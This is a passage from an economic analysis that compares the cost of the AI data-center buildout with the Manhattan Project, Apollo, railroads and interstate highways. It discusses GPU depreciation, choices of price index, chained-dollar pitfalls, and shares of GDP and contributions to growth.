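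Brightman bases his three-year life on a different test, in which a chip is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it. By his numbers, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* acknowledges that such a chip stays in service because it still covers its running costs.

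The result of that test depends heavily on the rent. With Zeoli's running costs and hours of use, an H100 earns about $8,000 a year at the October 2025 rent, which equals its yearly depreciation over five years and leaves nothing for the cost of capital. At the March 2026 rent it earns about $12,000 and passes comfortably at ordinary interest rates. The purchase price is already spent by the fourth year, so an owner deciding whether to keep the chip can ignore it. But if a site has no spare power, an old chip takes up electrical capacity that a new one would use better, and the owner may retire it while it still earns money. A glut of chips would also push rents down again.

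Used chip prices would give a more direct answer, but few used chips are sold. Rajgopal warns that prices in such a thin market swing with shortages and gluts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Rents are the best evidence available, but they cover chips from 2020 and 2022, not the ones companies now buy most.

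### What the state programs left behind

Large programs of the past also bought things that wore out quickly, and one set of rules should cover them all.

| Asset | Years in its main use |
|---|---|
| Y-12 uranium separators, Oak Ridge | 1944–46 |
| K-25 uranium plant building, Oak Ridge | 1945–64 |
| B Reactor, Hanford | 1944–68 |
| Saturn V rockets | One flight each |
| Apollo's main launch complex in Florida | 1967 to the present |
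| Interstate highways | 1950s to the present |

Y-12, which used magnets to separate uranium, cost about $478 million, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's spending through 1945. K-25 did the same work far more cheaply by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. By the end of 1946, less than three years after the first of Y-12's separators started, the government had shut down nearly all of them. They still worked, but a better technology had made them uneconomic, as Burry and Brightman predict will happen to AI chips. The buildings lasted longer, and the site still makes parts for nuclear weapons.

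K-25 enriched uranium for nearly two decades, and newer buildings beside it continued until 1985. Hanford's three wartime reactors made plutonium into the 1960s. Hanford also left radioactive waste, most of it from Cold War production, and the Energy Department expects the remaining cleanup to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The capital stock formula omits this liability and depreciates an old plant to zero, although the site's true value may be far below zero.

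Apollo's hardware had the shortest life of all. Thirteen Saturn V rockets flew between 1967 and 1973, each only once. Launch vehicles cost $9.4 billion, including their design and testing, which was more than a third of Dreier's $25.8 billion total. The ground facilities, which accounted for less than a fifth of Apollo's cost, lasted much longer. The launch complex in Florida later served the Space Shuttle for three decades and, in 2022, the first flight of Artemis, NASA's new Moon program.

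The highways come closest to the 50-year asset in the worked example. BEA assumes a life of about 45 years for roads. Some parts wear out much sooner, so highway agencies resurface pavement every decade or two and rebuild bridges. The land and earthworks beneath them need little replacement, so the network from the 1950s and 1960s still carries traffic.

Critics such as Paul Kedrosky object that AI data centers are short-lived, unlike railroads. *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) draws the same contrast with railroads and telecom networks. The objection is sound for railroads and highways, where a fair comparison of what remains has to use net investment. It isn't a reason to reject comparisons with Apollo or the Manhattan Project, because a server that earns money for six years lasts longer than a rocket that flew once and at least twice as long as the Manhattan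 Project's separators at Y-12.

The stronger difference between Apollo and AI is that AI computing capacity requires continued spending to maintain. NASA stopped buying Saturn V rockets when it had enough for its planned landings, and this did not diminish what its earlier missions had achieved. A cloud company that stopped buying servers would lose most of its computing capacity within about a decade, along with the customers who rely on it.

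## Price indexes

NASA spent $25.8 billion on Apollo from fiscal 1960 to fiscal 1973, while U.S. prices rose by about half. The total therefore adds together dollars of different value, all worth far more than a dollar today. A price index corrects for this by tracking what a chosen list of purchases, called a basket, costs from year to year.

To convert a program's cost, an analyst multiplies each year's spending by the rise in the index since that year and then adds up the results:

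Real cost = Σ Sₜ × (P_b ÷ Pₜ)

Spending in year t, Sₜ, is converted to base-year dollars as Sₜ × P_b / Pₜ, where Pₜ and P_b are the price index in year t and in the base year. FRED's *Gross domestic product (chain-type price index)* (2026), a table from the St. Louis Fed's data service, gives the index as 15.7 in 1961, 23.3 in 1973 and 129.0 in 2025. A dollar spent in 1961 is therefore $8.24 in 2025 dollars, and a dollar spent in 1973 is $5.53.

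Converting a program's total cost as if it were all spent in one year can produce large errors. Apollo's $25.8 billion becomes $143 billion if treated as 1973 money and $215 billion if treated as 1960 money. The range is wider for the interstate highways, which took more than three decades to build. Their $128.9 billion becomes $271 billion if treated as 1991 money and $1.1 trillion if treated as 1957 money. Al Jazeera's figure of $620 billion in 2024 dollars falls between the two, as a year-by-year conversion should.

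The 1956 highway act authorized a specific amount of federal money for each year, so each year's amount can be converted separately. The total of roughly $25 billion comes to about $197 billion in 2025 dollars, or $219 billion with the states' 10% share. If Al Jazeera's figure is sound, the finished system cost about three times as much as planned after adjusting for inflation. In nominal dollars, it appears to have cost nearly five times as much.

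### What each index covers

The consumer price index (CPI) covers what households buy, such as food, housing and transport. The GDP price index, or GDP deflator, also covers machinery, buildings and government services. Consumer prices rose about tenfold between 1966 and 2025, while the GDP price index rose 7.6-fold. Part of the gap arose because the CPI long used a fixed basket, which did not account for households switching to goods that had become relatively cheaper.

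NASA has its own price index, the New Start Index, which tracks the prices of a basket of goods and services meant to represent the agency's work. The forecasting firm IHS Markit supplied the price changes. NASA uses the index to estimate the cost of projects that have no contractor yet and to make the costs of past missions comparable. Aerospace companies build spacecraft in small numbers, largely by hand and with highly skilled workers, so automation has done less to hold down their costs than in most of the economy.

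Construction costs also tend to rise at a different rate from general prices. Zarenski (2026) put construction inflation at 4.6% in 2025, when the GDP price index rose 2.8%. If spending on data center buildings had risen 10% that year, developers would have built about 5% more, but adjusting with the GDP price index would have given an increase of 7%. Construction input prices rose 8% to 10% in 2026, and Zarenski expected builders to keep passing those increases on to customers.

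A wage index measures how much labor a sum could hire. In *Defining Measures of Worth*, Williamson and Cain compared gasoline at $1.09 a gallon in December 2001 and $4.93 in June 2022. The price rose 4.5-fold in nominal dollars and 2.7-fold after adjustment for consumer prices, but the time an unskilled worker needed to earn the price of ten gallons rose only 1.9-fold, from 56 to 107 minutes. They argue that the CPI, though almost universally used for such comparisons, is often misleading, and they recommend reporting more than one measure.

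### Apollo in 2025 dollars

Dreier converted Apollo's costs year by year with NASA's index because consumer price indexes measure household purchases. The result is $309 billion in 2025 dollars, 12 times the nominal total. An old note in his table still gives the amounts as 2020 dollars, but The Planetary Society lists the 2025 edition of the index as the table's source.

The conversion rate differs between parts of the program. The $864 million spent on the Saturn I, an early rocket, becomes $13 billion, or about 15 times as much. Development and operations, where more of the money was spent later, rise only about tenfold. The total also depends on more than the NASA index. In his spreadsheet for the 2024 version, which came to $298 billion, Dreier converted the construction of facilities with an index of production workers' pay.

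The consumer price index (CPI) gives a lower figure than NASA's index. Apollo's spending centered on 1966 and 1967, and the Minneapolis Fed's CPI data show that prices in 2025 were 9.6 to 9.9 times as high as in those years, so $25.8 billion becomes about $250 billion. This is probably the source of the low end of TechRadar's $250–300 billion range, while NASA's index accounts for the high end.

The total is about $190 billion with the GDP price index. Stine's widely quoted $98 billion uses the same index, but it starts from the faulty $19.4 billion and adjusts for inflation only to 2008. The steps from $98 billion to Dreier's $309 billion follow, assuming that NASA spent the missing $6.4 billion at about the same time as the rest.

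| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| $19.4 billion in 2008 dollars, GDP price index | 98 |
| Starting from $25.8 billion | +32 |
| Converting to 2025 dollars | +61 |
| Subtotal, GDP price index | 191 |
| Using NASA's index | +118 |
| Dreier's total | 309 |

The choice of index accounts for more than half of the gap. NASA's index rose by about 4.2% a year and the GDP price index by about 3.4%, a small difference that compounded over almost sixty years.

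Dreier describes his result as what NASA would be spending on Apollo now. That assumes NASA would repeat the program with largely the same 1960s methods at today's aerospace prices. Modern electronics and design software would make some of the work cheaper, but an index of NASA's purchases can't show by how much. The GDP price index gives only the amount of general American output that Apollo's money could have bought, in today's prices.

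The choice of price index affects how AI spending compares with Apollo. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. Ignoring one year's inflation, that is 3.8 times Apollo's cost using the GDP price index, 2.9 times using consumer prices and 2.4 times using NASA's index.

### The Manhattan Project

Conversions of the Manhattan Project's cost to current dollars usually range from about $30 billion to $50 billion. Monthly spending records allow a proper conversion, year by year. With the GDP price index, the $939 million spent in 1944 becomes $13.6 billion in 2025 dollars, and the $610 million spent in 1945 becomes $8.6 billion. Total spending is about $28 billion through 1945 and about $31 billion through 1946. With consumer prices, those totals are $35 billion and $39 billion.

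Published figures are harder to compare, since they mix closing dates, indexes and base years.

| Source | Nominal total | Index | Result, in dollars of | Carried to 2025 with the GDP price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stine | $2.2 billion | GDP price index | $22 billion (2008) | $32 billion |
| Brookings | $1.89 billion | Unnamed | $21.6 billion (1996) | $41 billion |
| Wellerstein, 2013 | $1.89 billion | Production workers' pay | $30 billion (2012) | $42 billion |
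| Tunguz | About $2 billion | Consumer prices | $36 billion (2025) | $36 billion |

Tunguz states that he adjusted all his historical figures with consumer prices, and $2 billion in 1945 dollars does come to $36 billion with that adjustment. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* treated all the spending as 1944 dollars, because 1944 was the year of highest spending and nobody knows what each site spent in each year. It then multiplied the total by 11.4 to convert it to 1996 dollars. From 1944 to 1996, the GDP price index rose only 7.7-fold and consumer prices 8.9-fold, so Brookings must have used some other index.

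In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), the historian Alex Wellerstein put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $20–40 billion in 2011 dollars. He preferred the high end, arguing that the bomb was a large capital project and that the GDP deflator suits such projects better than consumer prices. "Atomic bombs are not really consumer goods," he wrote. The argument is sound, but it supports the low end of his range. The deflator converts $2 billion in 1945 dollars to about $20 billion in 2011 dollars, while consumer prices give about $25 billion. Only a wage index, or scaling by the size of the economy, would come near $40 billion.

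In 2013 Wellerstein estimated the Manhattan Project's cost at $30 billion using an index of production workers' pay, because most of the project's work was construction. Pay has risen faster than prices since then, so the same calculation for 2025 would give close to $50 billion, the top of the usual range.

Using a wage index to estimate what a program would cost to repeat assumes that today's workers would need as many hours as the workers of 1944, although workers in most industries now produce far more per hour. Construction is a partial exception. Zarenski found that the volume of American construction fell 10% over the last two years while construction employment rose 1.5%. Wages are therefore a more reasonable guide for plants such as K-25 and Hanford, which were mostly construction, than for a factory product.

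The same GDP price index raises the Congressional Research Service's figure for federal energy research from $118 billion in 2008 dollars to $173 billion in 2025 dollars. Schwartz's total for nuclear weapons through 1996 rises from nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars to about $10 trillion in 2025 dollars.

Inflation matters much less for comparisons within the AI buildout, because most of the spending is recent. The five hyperscalers' $97 billion of capital expenditure in 2020 is $119 billion in 2025 dollars. By 2025, their spending had quadrupled in nominal terms and more than tripled in real terms.

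### Why real spending on computers misleads

With old programs, the danger lies in too little adjustment. With computers, official statistics adjust so much that the results become easy to misuse.

A server bought in 2025 does far more work than one bought for the same price in 2020. Statisticians at BEA count that improvement as a fall in price. Since the mid-1980s they have used the hedonic method, which the economist Zvi Griliches pioneered. They estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, then use that to calculate what an unchanged machine would cost. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers in each of two years, and the second year's servers cost the same but are 50% more powerful in the features the statisticians measure. The price index falls by a third, and real investment rises to $150 million.

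Epoch AI notes that American investment in computers has grown faster in real terms than in nominal terms, while data center construction has grown more slowly in real terms than in nominal terms because building costs have risen.

Falling computer prices also distort totals. Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. In *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, Whelan (2000) calculated that real GDP growth in 1998 was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Older prices gave each new computer more weight because computing power had once been extremely expensive.

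BEA now calculates each year's growth from the prices of that year and the year before, then links the yearly growth rates into a chain. Economists call the resulting amounts chained dollars. The growth rates no longer depend on the base year, but the parts no longer add up to the total. For example, suppose a country spends $50 a year on computers and $50 on buildings. The price of computers halves every year, so the same $50 buys twice as many, while the price of buildings never changes.

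| Year | Computers, real | Buildings, real | Simple sum | Chained total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 141 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 50 | 450 | 283 |
| 4 | 800 | 50 | 850 | 400 |

In the first year, investment grows 50% at the old prices and 33% at the new ones. BEA's formula takes the geometric mean of the two, which is 41%. By the fourth year, real computer investment is twice as large as real total investment, which includes it. An analyst who divided one by the other would report that computers make up 200% of investment, even though the country has spent exactly half its investment money on them every year.

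This mistake has appeared in research. Whelan found that real investment in information-processing equipment, divided by real equipment investment, rose from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998, while its share of the dollars companies actually spent rose from 22% to 34%. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP also gives the wrong answer. By that method, the rest of the economy grew 2.1% a year from 1996 to 1998, and computers added 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. Calculated correctly, the rest grew 3.2% a year and computers added about 0.6 points.

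Whelan and BEA both advise using nominal shares for questions about how a country divides its resources. For questions about growth, BEA publishes each category's contribution, and these contributions can be added up. Shares of GDP such as the Journal's 2.1% for AI in 2026 are nominal, so they suit questions about dividing resources. The rough estimate of $185 billion a year for American AI investment, built from Apricitas' data, is reliable only as an order of magnitude, because it adds a price-adjusted increase in computer investment to construction and networking in nominal dollars.

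The rule also means that, in chained dollars, the capital stock formula holds for servers alone or buildings alone, but not for the two together. Whelan showed that applying the formula to the whole American capital stock made the average depreciation rate appear to rise from 4.0% in 1960 to 8.3% in 1997. Weighting each asset's own rate by its share of the nominal stock gave a rise from 5.8% to 7.0%. Estimating the depreciation of AI data centers from official real totals would probably exaggerate it in the same way.

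### How much computing power a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimated the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 through 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (plausible range 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The rate is 45% in nominal dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes little difference.

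The performance per dollar of AI chips grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Individual chips have become more expensive, but their performance has grown much faster than their price. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, adjusted for inflation, and has about 200 times the performance.

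If computing prices kept falling at the average rate through 2026, a dollar spent on chips that year would buy about 3.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent in 2023, with a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.6. This difference remains even though both are real dollars, because the CPI used to adjust them tracks the prices of things like groceries and rent, which rose while the price of computing fell.

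The gain can be smaller in practice. Epoch AI used the peak speeds on chip specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. It priced Google's and Amazon's own chips near what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. The figures also cover only the chips. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's one-gigawatt campus, and the other third goes to buildings and power systems, which aren't getting cheaper. Newer chips partly offset this by doing more work per watt, so each building holds more computing power.

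Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks a similar measure over a longer period. It also uses purchase prices, and it leaves out electricity and cooling. A lab that rents its chips may see a different trend, at least for a while. Rents for H100 chips on one-year contracts rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, even though the newest chips gave buyers more performance per dollar.

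Chip price indexes leave out improvements in software, which also make computing go further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected past and current prices for running AI models on standard tests. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year because of better hardware, better algorithms and market forces. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the decline at about 13-fold a year. These figures describe how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. Much of the progress in the best scores, according to *The Price of Progress*, came from using more expensive models, so a frontier lab's bills can rise even as older abilities become much cheaper.

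### Which index for which question

The GDP price index is the best single choice for comparing several programs in today's dollars, because it covers the buildings, machines and services they all bought and treats each program alike. Mixing indexes can change the result a great deal. Apollo cost about six times as much as the Manhattan Project when the GDP price index is used for both. The ratio rises to ten when Dreier's Apollo total, which uses the NASA index, is compared with a GDP-index figure for the Manhattan Project.

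The CPI is suited to asking what taxpayers or shareholders could have bought for themselves with the money. MeasuringWorth's guide *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* recommends the GDP deflator or a wage index for estimating what a project would cost in today's materials and labor. An agency planning to repeat a program needs an index specific to that kind of work, such as NASA's for a Moon landing or a construction index for a highway. Someone estimating how many AI models a budget could train needs the price of computing, because an estimate based on consumer prices would be misleading within a year.

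A price index cannot correct a total that covers the wrong costs, so the $98 billion figure for Apollo remains too low however it is converted. An index also needs prices from both years. AI chips did not exist in 1966, so using a computer price index to convert the cost of a 2026 data center to 1966 dollars gives no useful result. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion forecast runs through 2032, and future inflation is unknown. If general inflation averaged 2.5%, a dollar spent in 2032 would be worth about 84 cents in 2025 money.

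Even a perfect price conversion would not show how large a program was relative to the economy of its time, which its cost as a share of GDP measures better.

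## Share of GDP and other measures of national effort

A program's GDP share is its spending in one year divided by that year's gross domestic product, both in nominal dollars. Its cumulative GDP share is the sum of those yearly shares, expressed as a percentage of one year's GDP:

Cumulative share = Σ (Sₜ ÷ Yₜ)

Sₜ is the program's spending in year t, and Yₜ is GDP in the same year.

Share of GDP measures sacrifice better than real dollars do, because the same real sum is a greater burden on a smaller economy. The Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944, about $13.6 billion in 2025 dollars by the GDP price index. That was about 0.44% of GDP in 1944 but would have been less than 0.05% in 2025, because the economy produced roughly a tenth as much in 1944. A government would have to spend about $135 billion a year to divert the same fraction of output today.

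A program's share of GDP doesn't show how much it built. Congress authorized $2.2 billion a year for the interstate highways from 1960 to 1967, but the share of GDP this represented fell from 0.41% to 0.26% because GDP grew from about $540 billion to $860 billion. Conversely, if buyers had spent a constant share of GDP on AI chips from 2023 to 2026, they would have bought more than three times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2023.

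### Rival shares for the same booms

Published GDP shares for a single boom can differ by a factor of five. Most of the figures below come from Van Nieuwerburgh's two drafts, the Journal's chart and Tunguz's list. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026), Liaquat Ahamed, a historian who has written a book on the railroad boom of the 1870s, puts that boom at 2% to 3% of GDP.

| Boom | Source | Period | Percent of GDP |
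|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | The Journal | 1850–59, average | 2.0 |
| Railroads | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 1865–90, average | 2.4 |
| Railroads | Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 1870–90, average | 2.24 |
| Railroads | Ahamed | 1870s | 2–3 |
| Railroads | Tunguz | 1870 only | 6.0 |
| Electrification | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 1905–25, average | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | The Journal | 1955–70, average | 0.4 |
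| Interstate highways | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 1956–73, average | 1.6 |
| Interstate highways | Tunguz | 1964 only | 2.0 |
| Telecom and fiber | Van Nieuwerburgh, March | 1996–2003, average | 0.8 |
| Telecom and fiber | Van Nieuwerburgh, September | 1996–2003, average | 1.1 |
| Telecom and fiber | Tunguz, Slok | 2000 only | 1.2 |

Some of the gaps come from comparing an average with a single year. A Columbia Business School article on Van Nieuwerburgh's research described his March forecast for AI, which averages 2.8% of GDP, as larger than the railroad boom at its peak. But the 2.4% he used for railroads is an average over 26 years. If Tunguz's figure of 6.0% for 1870 is right, the AI forecast is less than half the railroad peak.

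The ranking can also change when programs are compared by cumulative share of GDP instead of annual average. Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast for AI has the highest annual average, 3.63% of GDP over eight years, which adds up to 29% of one year's GDP. Railroads averaged 2.24% a year, but over 21 years that adds up to 47%. Electrification adds up to 23% and telecom to 9%.

A claim circulates online that peak railroad spending reached about 20% of American GDP. A forum commenter, tripletao, looked for a source and didn't find one. The claim may come from mistaking a ten-year total for a single year's share, since the Journal's figure of 2.0% a year for the 1850s adds up to 20% over the decade.

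#### Railroads

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of average railroad investment fell from 2.4% to 2.24% of GDP when he moved the start of the period from 1865 to 1870. For the dates alone to explain the drop, investment would have to have averaged about 3.1% of GDP from 1865 to 1869. Builders laid far less track a year then than in the 1870s and 1880s, so he probably also changed his source or method.

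In an October interview reported by EconoTimes, he said that he had calculated the historical shares on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His AI figure includes servers, which make up about two-thirds of a campus's cost. Counting only buildings and power systems, the nearest match to track and stations, would cut the AI forecast from 3.63% to about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad share. It would be better to add trains to the railroad figure, since a railroad is useless without them. The railroad share would match the AI forecast if trains had cost about 60% as much as the rest of the railroad investment.

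Tunguz's 6.0% is much weaker evidence than the averages. He credits economist Melville Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960), a standard statistical history, but took the number secondhand from an investment firm. His spending figure is also inconsistent with the 6.0% share. He gives railroad spending in 1870 as $18 billion in 2025 dollars, which consumer prices convert to about $0.7 billion in 1870 dollars. If that was 6.0% of GDP, then GDP was about $12 billion that year, but reconstructions usually put it below $8 billion. Either the spending figure is too high or the share is too low.

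According to Ulmer's *Trends and Cycles in Capital Formation by United States Railroads* (1954), the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, compiled their capital spending only for the period after 1911. Figures for earlier decades are estimates, and changes in Ulmer's investment series don't always match changes in the recorded amount of track and equipment.

Estimates for the same years can differ too. A College of William & Mary working paper, which tripletao quotes, gives 2.93% of GDP for the 1850s, about 1.5 times the Journal's 2.0%. It also gives 4.31% for 1848 to 1854, but it attributes that contribution to railroad investment "in these and in preceding years". The paper may therefore be counting income from older lines, in which case its figures would not be investment shares.

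#### Telecom and electrification

Van Nieuwerburgh raised telecom's average share of GDP from 0.8% to 1.1% between drafts. Both drafts cover 1996 to 2003, so a change of period can't explain the revision. The new average fits poorly with the single-year peak of 1.2% in 2000, because the other seven years would have to average almost 1.1%. Slok reports that telecom's share rose by 0.4 percentage points in the late 1990s, which puts its starting point near 0.8%, and that spending collapsed after 2000. Van Nieuwerburgh's September figure therefore probably includes spending that Slok's and Tunguz's figures leave out.

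Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives a 1.1% share for electrification without a source, and no comparable figure exists to check it against. The share would change considerably depending on whether it covers only power plants and lines or also factory motors and house wiring.

#### Were the interstates really 2% of GDP?

The two larger interstate shares are too large to be spending on the Interstate System alone. American GDP from 1956 through 1973 totaled about $14.3 trillion, so an average of 1.6% implies spending of roughly $230 billion. The whole construction program cost $128.9 billion through 1991. Even if the government had paid all of that by 1973, the average would have been only 0.9% of GDP.

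Tunguz's 2.0% for 1964 is too large, for the reasons given in the section on the state programs. The Journal's 0.4% implies about $43 billion from 1955 through 1970, or a third of the final cost. That share is believable because construction continued for another two decades at rising prices.

The 1.6%, like Tunguz's figure, most likely covers all public spending on roads, including city streets, county roads and repairs. That total can be a reasonable measure, since Americans in those years were rebuilding the country around the car. The matching figure today would be spending on all information technology. Carpinelli and colleagues put American investment in information processing equipment and software at about 4% of GDP in 2025. AI investment looks relatively small if data centers alone are compared with all roads, and relatively large if all technology spending is compared with the interstates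 alone.

### Weaknesses in the denominator

Official US GDP figures begin in 1929. For the nineteenth century, economists use reconstructions, the best known of which is Robert Gallman's. Rhode, in *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909*, explains that Gallman estimated yearly national product for 1834–59 and 1869–1909 but reported the estimates as decade averages. Gallman considered the yearly figures unsuitable for studying business cycles.

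The railroad share of GDP for a single year divides an estimate of spending by Gallman's estimate of output, which he did not trust from year to year. Averages over a decade or two are much more reliable because yearly errors partly cancel. Gallman's series also has no figures for 1860 to 1868, so an average that starts in 1865, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, needs another source for its first four years. That gap may be one reason Van Nieuwerburgh moved the start to 1870.

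#### Wartime output

GDP adds up goods at the prices buyers pay, on the assumption that prices roughly reflect what goods are worth. During the Second World War, the government was the only buyer of bombers and tanks. It negotiated their prices with contractors and also controlled wages and the prices of many civilian goods. Nobody knows what the same output would have sold for in a free market. If the negotiated prices were too high, GDP in 1944 is too large and the bomb project's share of it too small. Controls on civilian prices have the opposite effect.

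The war also enlarged the GDP against which the project is measured. Tunguz puts military spending in 1944 at 37.8% of GDP, though his worked example divides $63 billion by a GDP of $175 billion, which gives 36%. The official GDP figure for that year is around $213 billion, which would lower the share to 30%. If military spending was 30% to 38% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's 0.44% of GDP becomes 0.6% to 0.7% of nonmilitary GDP. This larger share better measures how much the project took from the civilian economy, but the project competed mainly with other military work for steel, copper and engineers.

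#### Forecasts of GDP

Calculating spending as a share of GDP through 2032 requires forecasts of both. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that nominal GDP would grow 5% a year. If GDP starts at $30.5 trillion in 2025 and grows at that rate, his $10.3 trillion spending forecast is about 3.5% of the eight-year total. With 3% growth, it is about 3.8%.

Changes in the spending forecast have mattered more so far. The March draft put spending at 2.8% of GDP, and the September draft puts it at 3.63%. In October, *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported the Brookings projection as $9 trillion, or 3.22% of GDP. The implied GDP over the eight years is about $280 trillion to $290 trillion in all three cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the spending forecast.

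#### World spending over American GDP

The most common error in AI comparisons is dividing worldwide spending by U.S. GDP. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy research institute, does this when it describes about $670 billion of spending by the largest U.S. technology companies as about 2% of U.S. GDP.

The error is large. The five hyperscalers expect to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, and American GDP is about $32 trillion.

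| Share of capex spent in the US | Billions of dollars | Percent of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 560 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 400 | 1.25 |

Epoch AI uses the 70% U.S. share. Carpinelli and colleagues report that about half of the world's data center capacity is in the United States, and that Microsoft's president said more than half of the company's roughly $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would be spent there. Half is probably too low for the hyperscalers, because much of the foreign capacity is in China and belongs to Chinese companies. Even at 70%, counting foreign spending as domestic adds 0.75% of GDP, nearly twice the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

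Global spending can be compared with world GDP instead of US GDP. Carnegie puts global spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, which is about 0.8% of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion. The alternative is to count only American spending, as Epoch AI does in its estimate from national statistics.

### A share of GDP and a contribution to growth

Reports on the AI boom often switch between AI investment's share of GDP and its contribution to GDP growth, which are different quantities. The share is the size of a spending category relative to the economy. The contribution is the part of the economy's growth that comes from that category, and it is approximately the category's share multiplied by its real growth rate. A category that stays at 3% of GDP while the economy grows 2% contributes only 0.06 percentage points to that growth, but a smaller category that doubles can contribute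 far more.

Investment in information processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter of 2025. Because it makes up about 4% of GDP, it contributed more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth. When Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports of the same kinds of goods, which add nothing to GDP, the contribution fell to almost 0.3 points.

| Quarter of 2025 | Growth of technology investment, annual rate | Contribution after imports, points | Contribution of consumers, points |
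|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second | 20% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Third | 5% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Bank of Italy economists estimated that technology investment accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth over the three quarters, after subtracting imports. Estimates that did not subtract imports were much higher. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. The research firm Evercore ISI put AI investment's contribution at 70% before subtracting imports, and its results after subtracting them were close to the Bank of Italy's.

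The one-fifth estimate may be too low. Statisticians may misclassify AI servers, and profits that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad may not fully appear as exports. When Carpinelli and colleagues added up the output of technology industries instead of spending on technology, technology's contribution to growth was about 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. This second method includes cloud and software services that companies sell, so it reflects more than the buildout. Both methods also count technology unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

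Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compares booms by how far and how fast their shares of GDP rose. On his figures, hyperscaler capex rises from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. The housing boom that ended in 2005 added 2.2 points, and the telecom boom added 0.4. The AI boom adds about 0.85 points a year in its fastest stretch, against 0.5 for housing. AI's share of GDP is less than half that of the housing boom, but it grows by more and in less time.

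The change in share is the right measure for judging effects on growth, including those of a collapse. Housing fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, and a severe recession followed. Slok warns that AI investment could fall as quickly as it rose. However, his numbers use worldwide capex and don't subtract imports. A drop in orders for servers built in Mexico or Vietnam would fall partly on those countries, so the American economy is less exposed than the raw shares imply. Houses need land and mostly local labor, so imports didn't soften the housing bust in this way.

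### Other denominators

A program's share of its funder's budget measures the priority the funder gave it. By Stine's figures for the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal outlays in its peak year, Apollo 2.2%, and federal energy research 0.5%. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP, but Apollo's share of the budget was more than twice as large because federal spending was about 40% of GDP during the war and about 18% in 1966.

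Share of federal outlays is not a useful measure of the AI buildout, because companies pay for most of it. The closest equivalent is capital spending as a share of operating cash flow, the cash companies earn from their business. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026, for the first time. No government program in these comparisons came close to using its sponsor's entire income. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative scale of AI investment, because a government has to pay for pensions, schools and an army out of its income, while operating cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its staff and suppliers.

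Measuring a boom as a share of total investment helps show what it displaced. American businesses were investing about $4.3 trillion a year in early 2026, so the hyperscalers' roughly $560 billion of American spending would be about 13% of that. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* found that data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release and technology investment as a whole grew by 50%. Total private productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because investment outside technology, software and research fell.

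That pattern suggests that other business investment, more than household consumption, made room for AI, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Higher interest rates would have discouraged other projects anyway, and companies may have postponed factories for reasons unrelated to data centers. There is some direct evidence of competition for resources, though. Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026), a digest of news reports, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the buildout was raising the price of labor, electricity and commercial property and reducing construction of houses and apartments.

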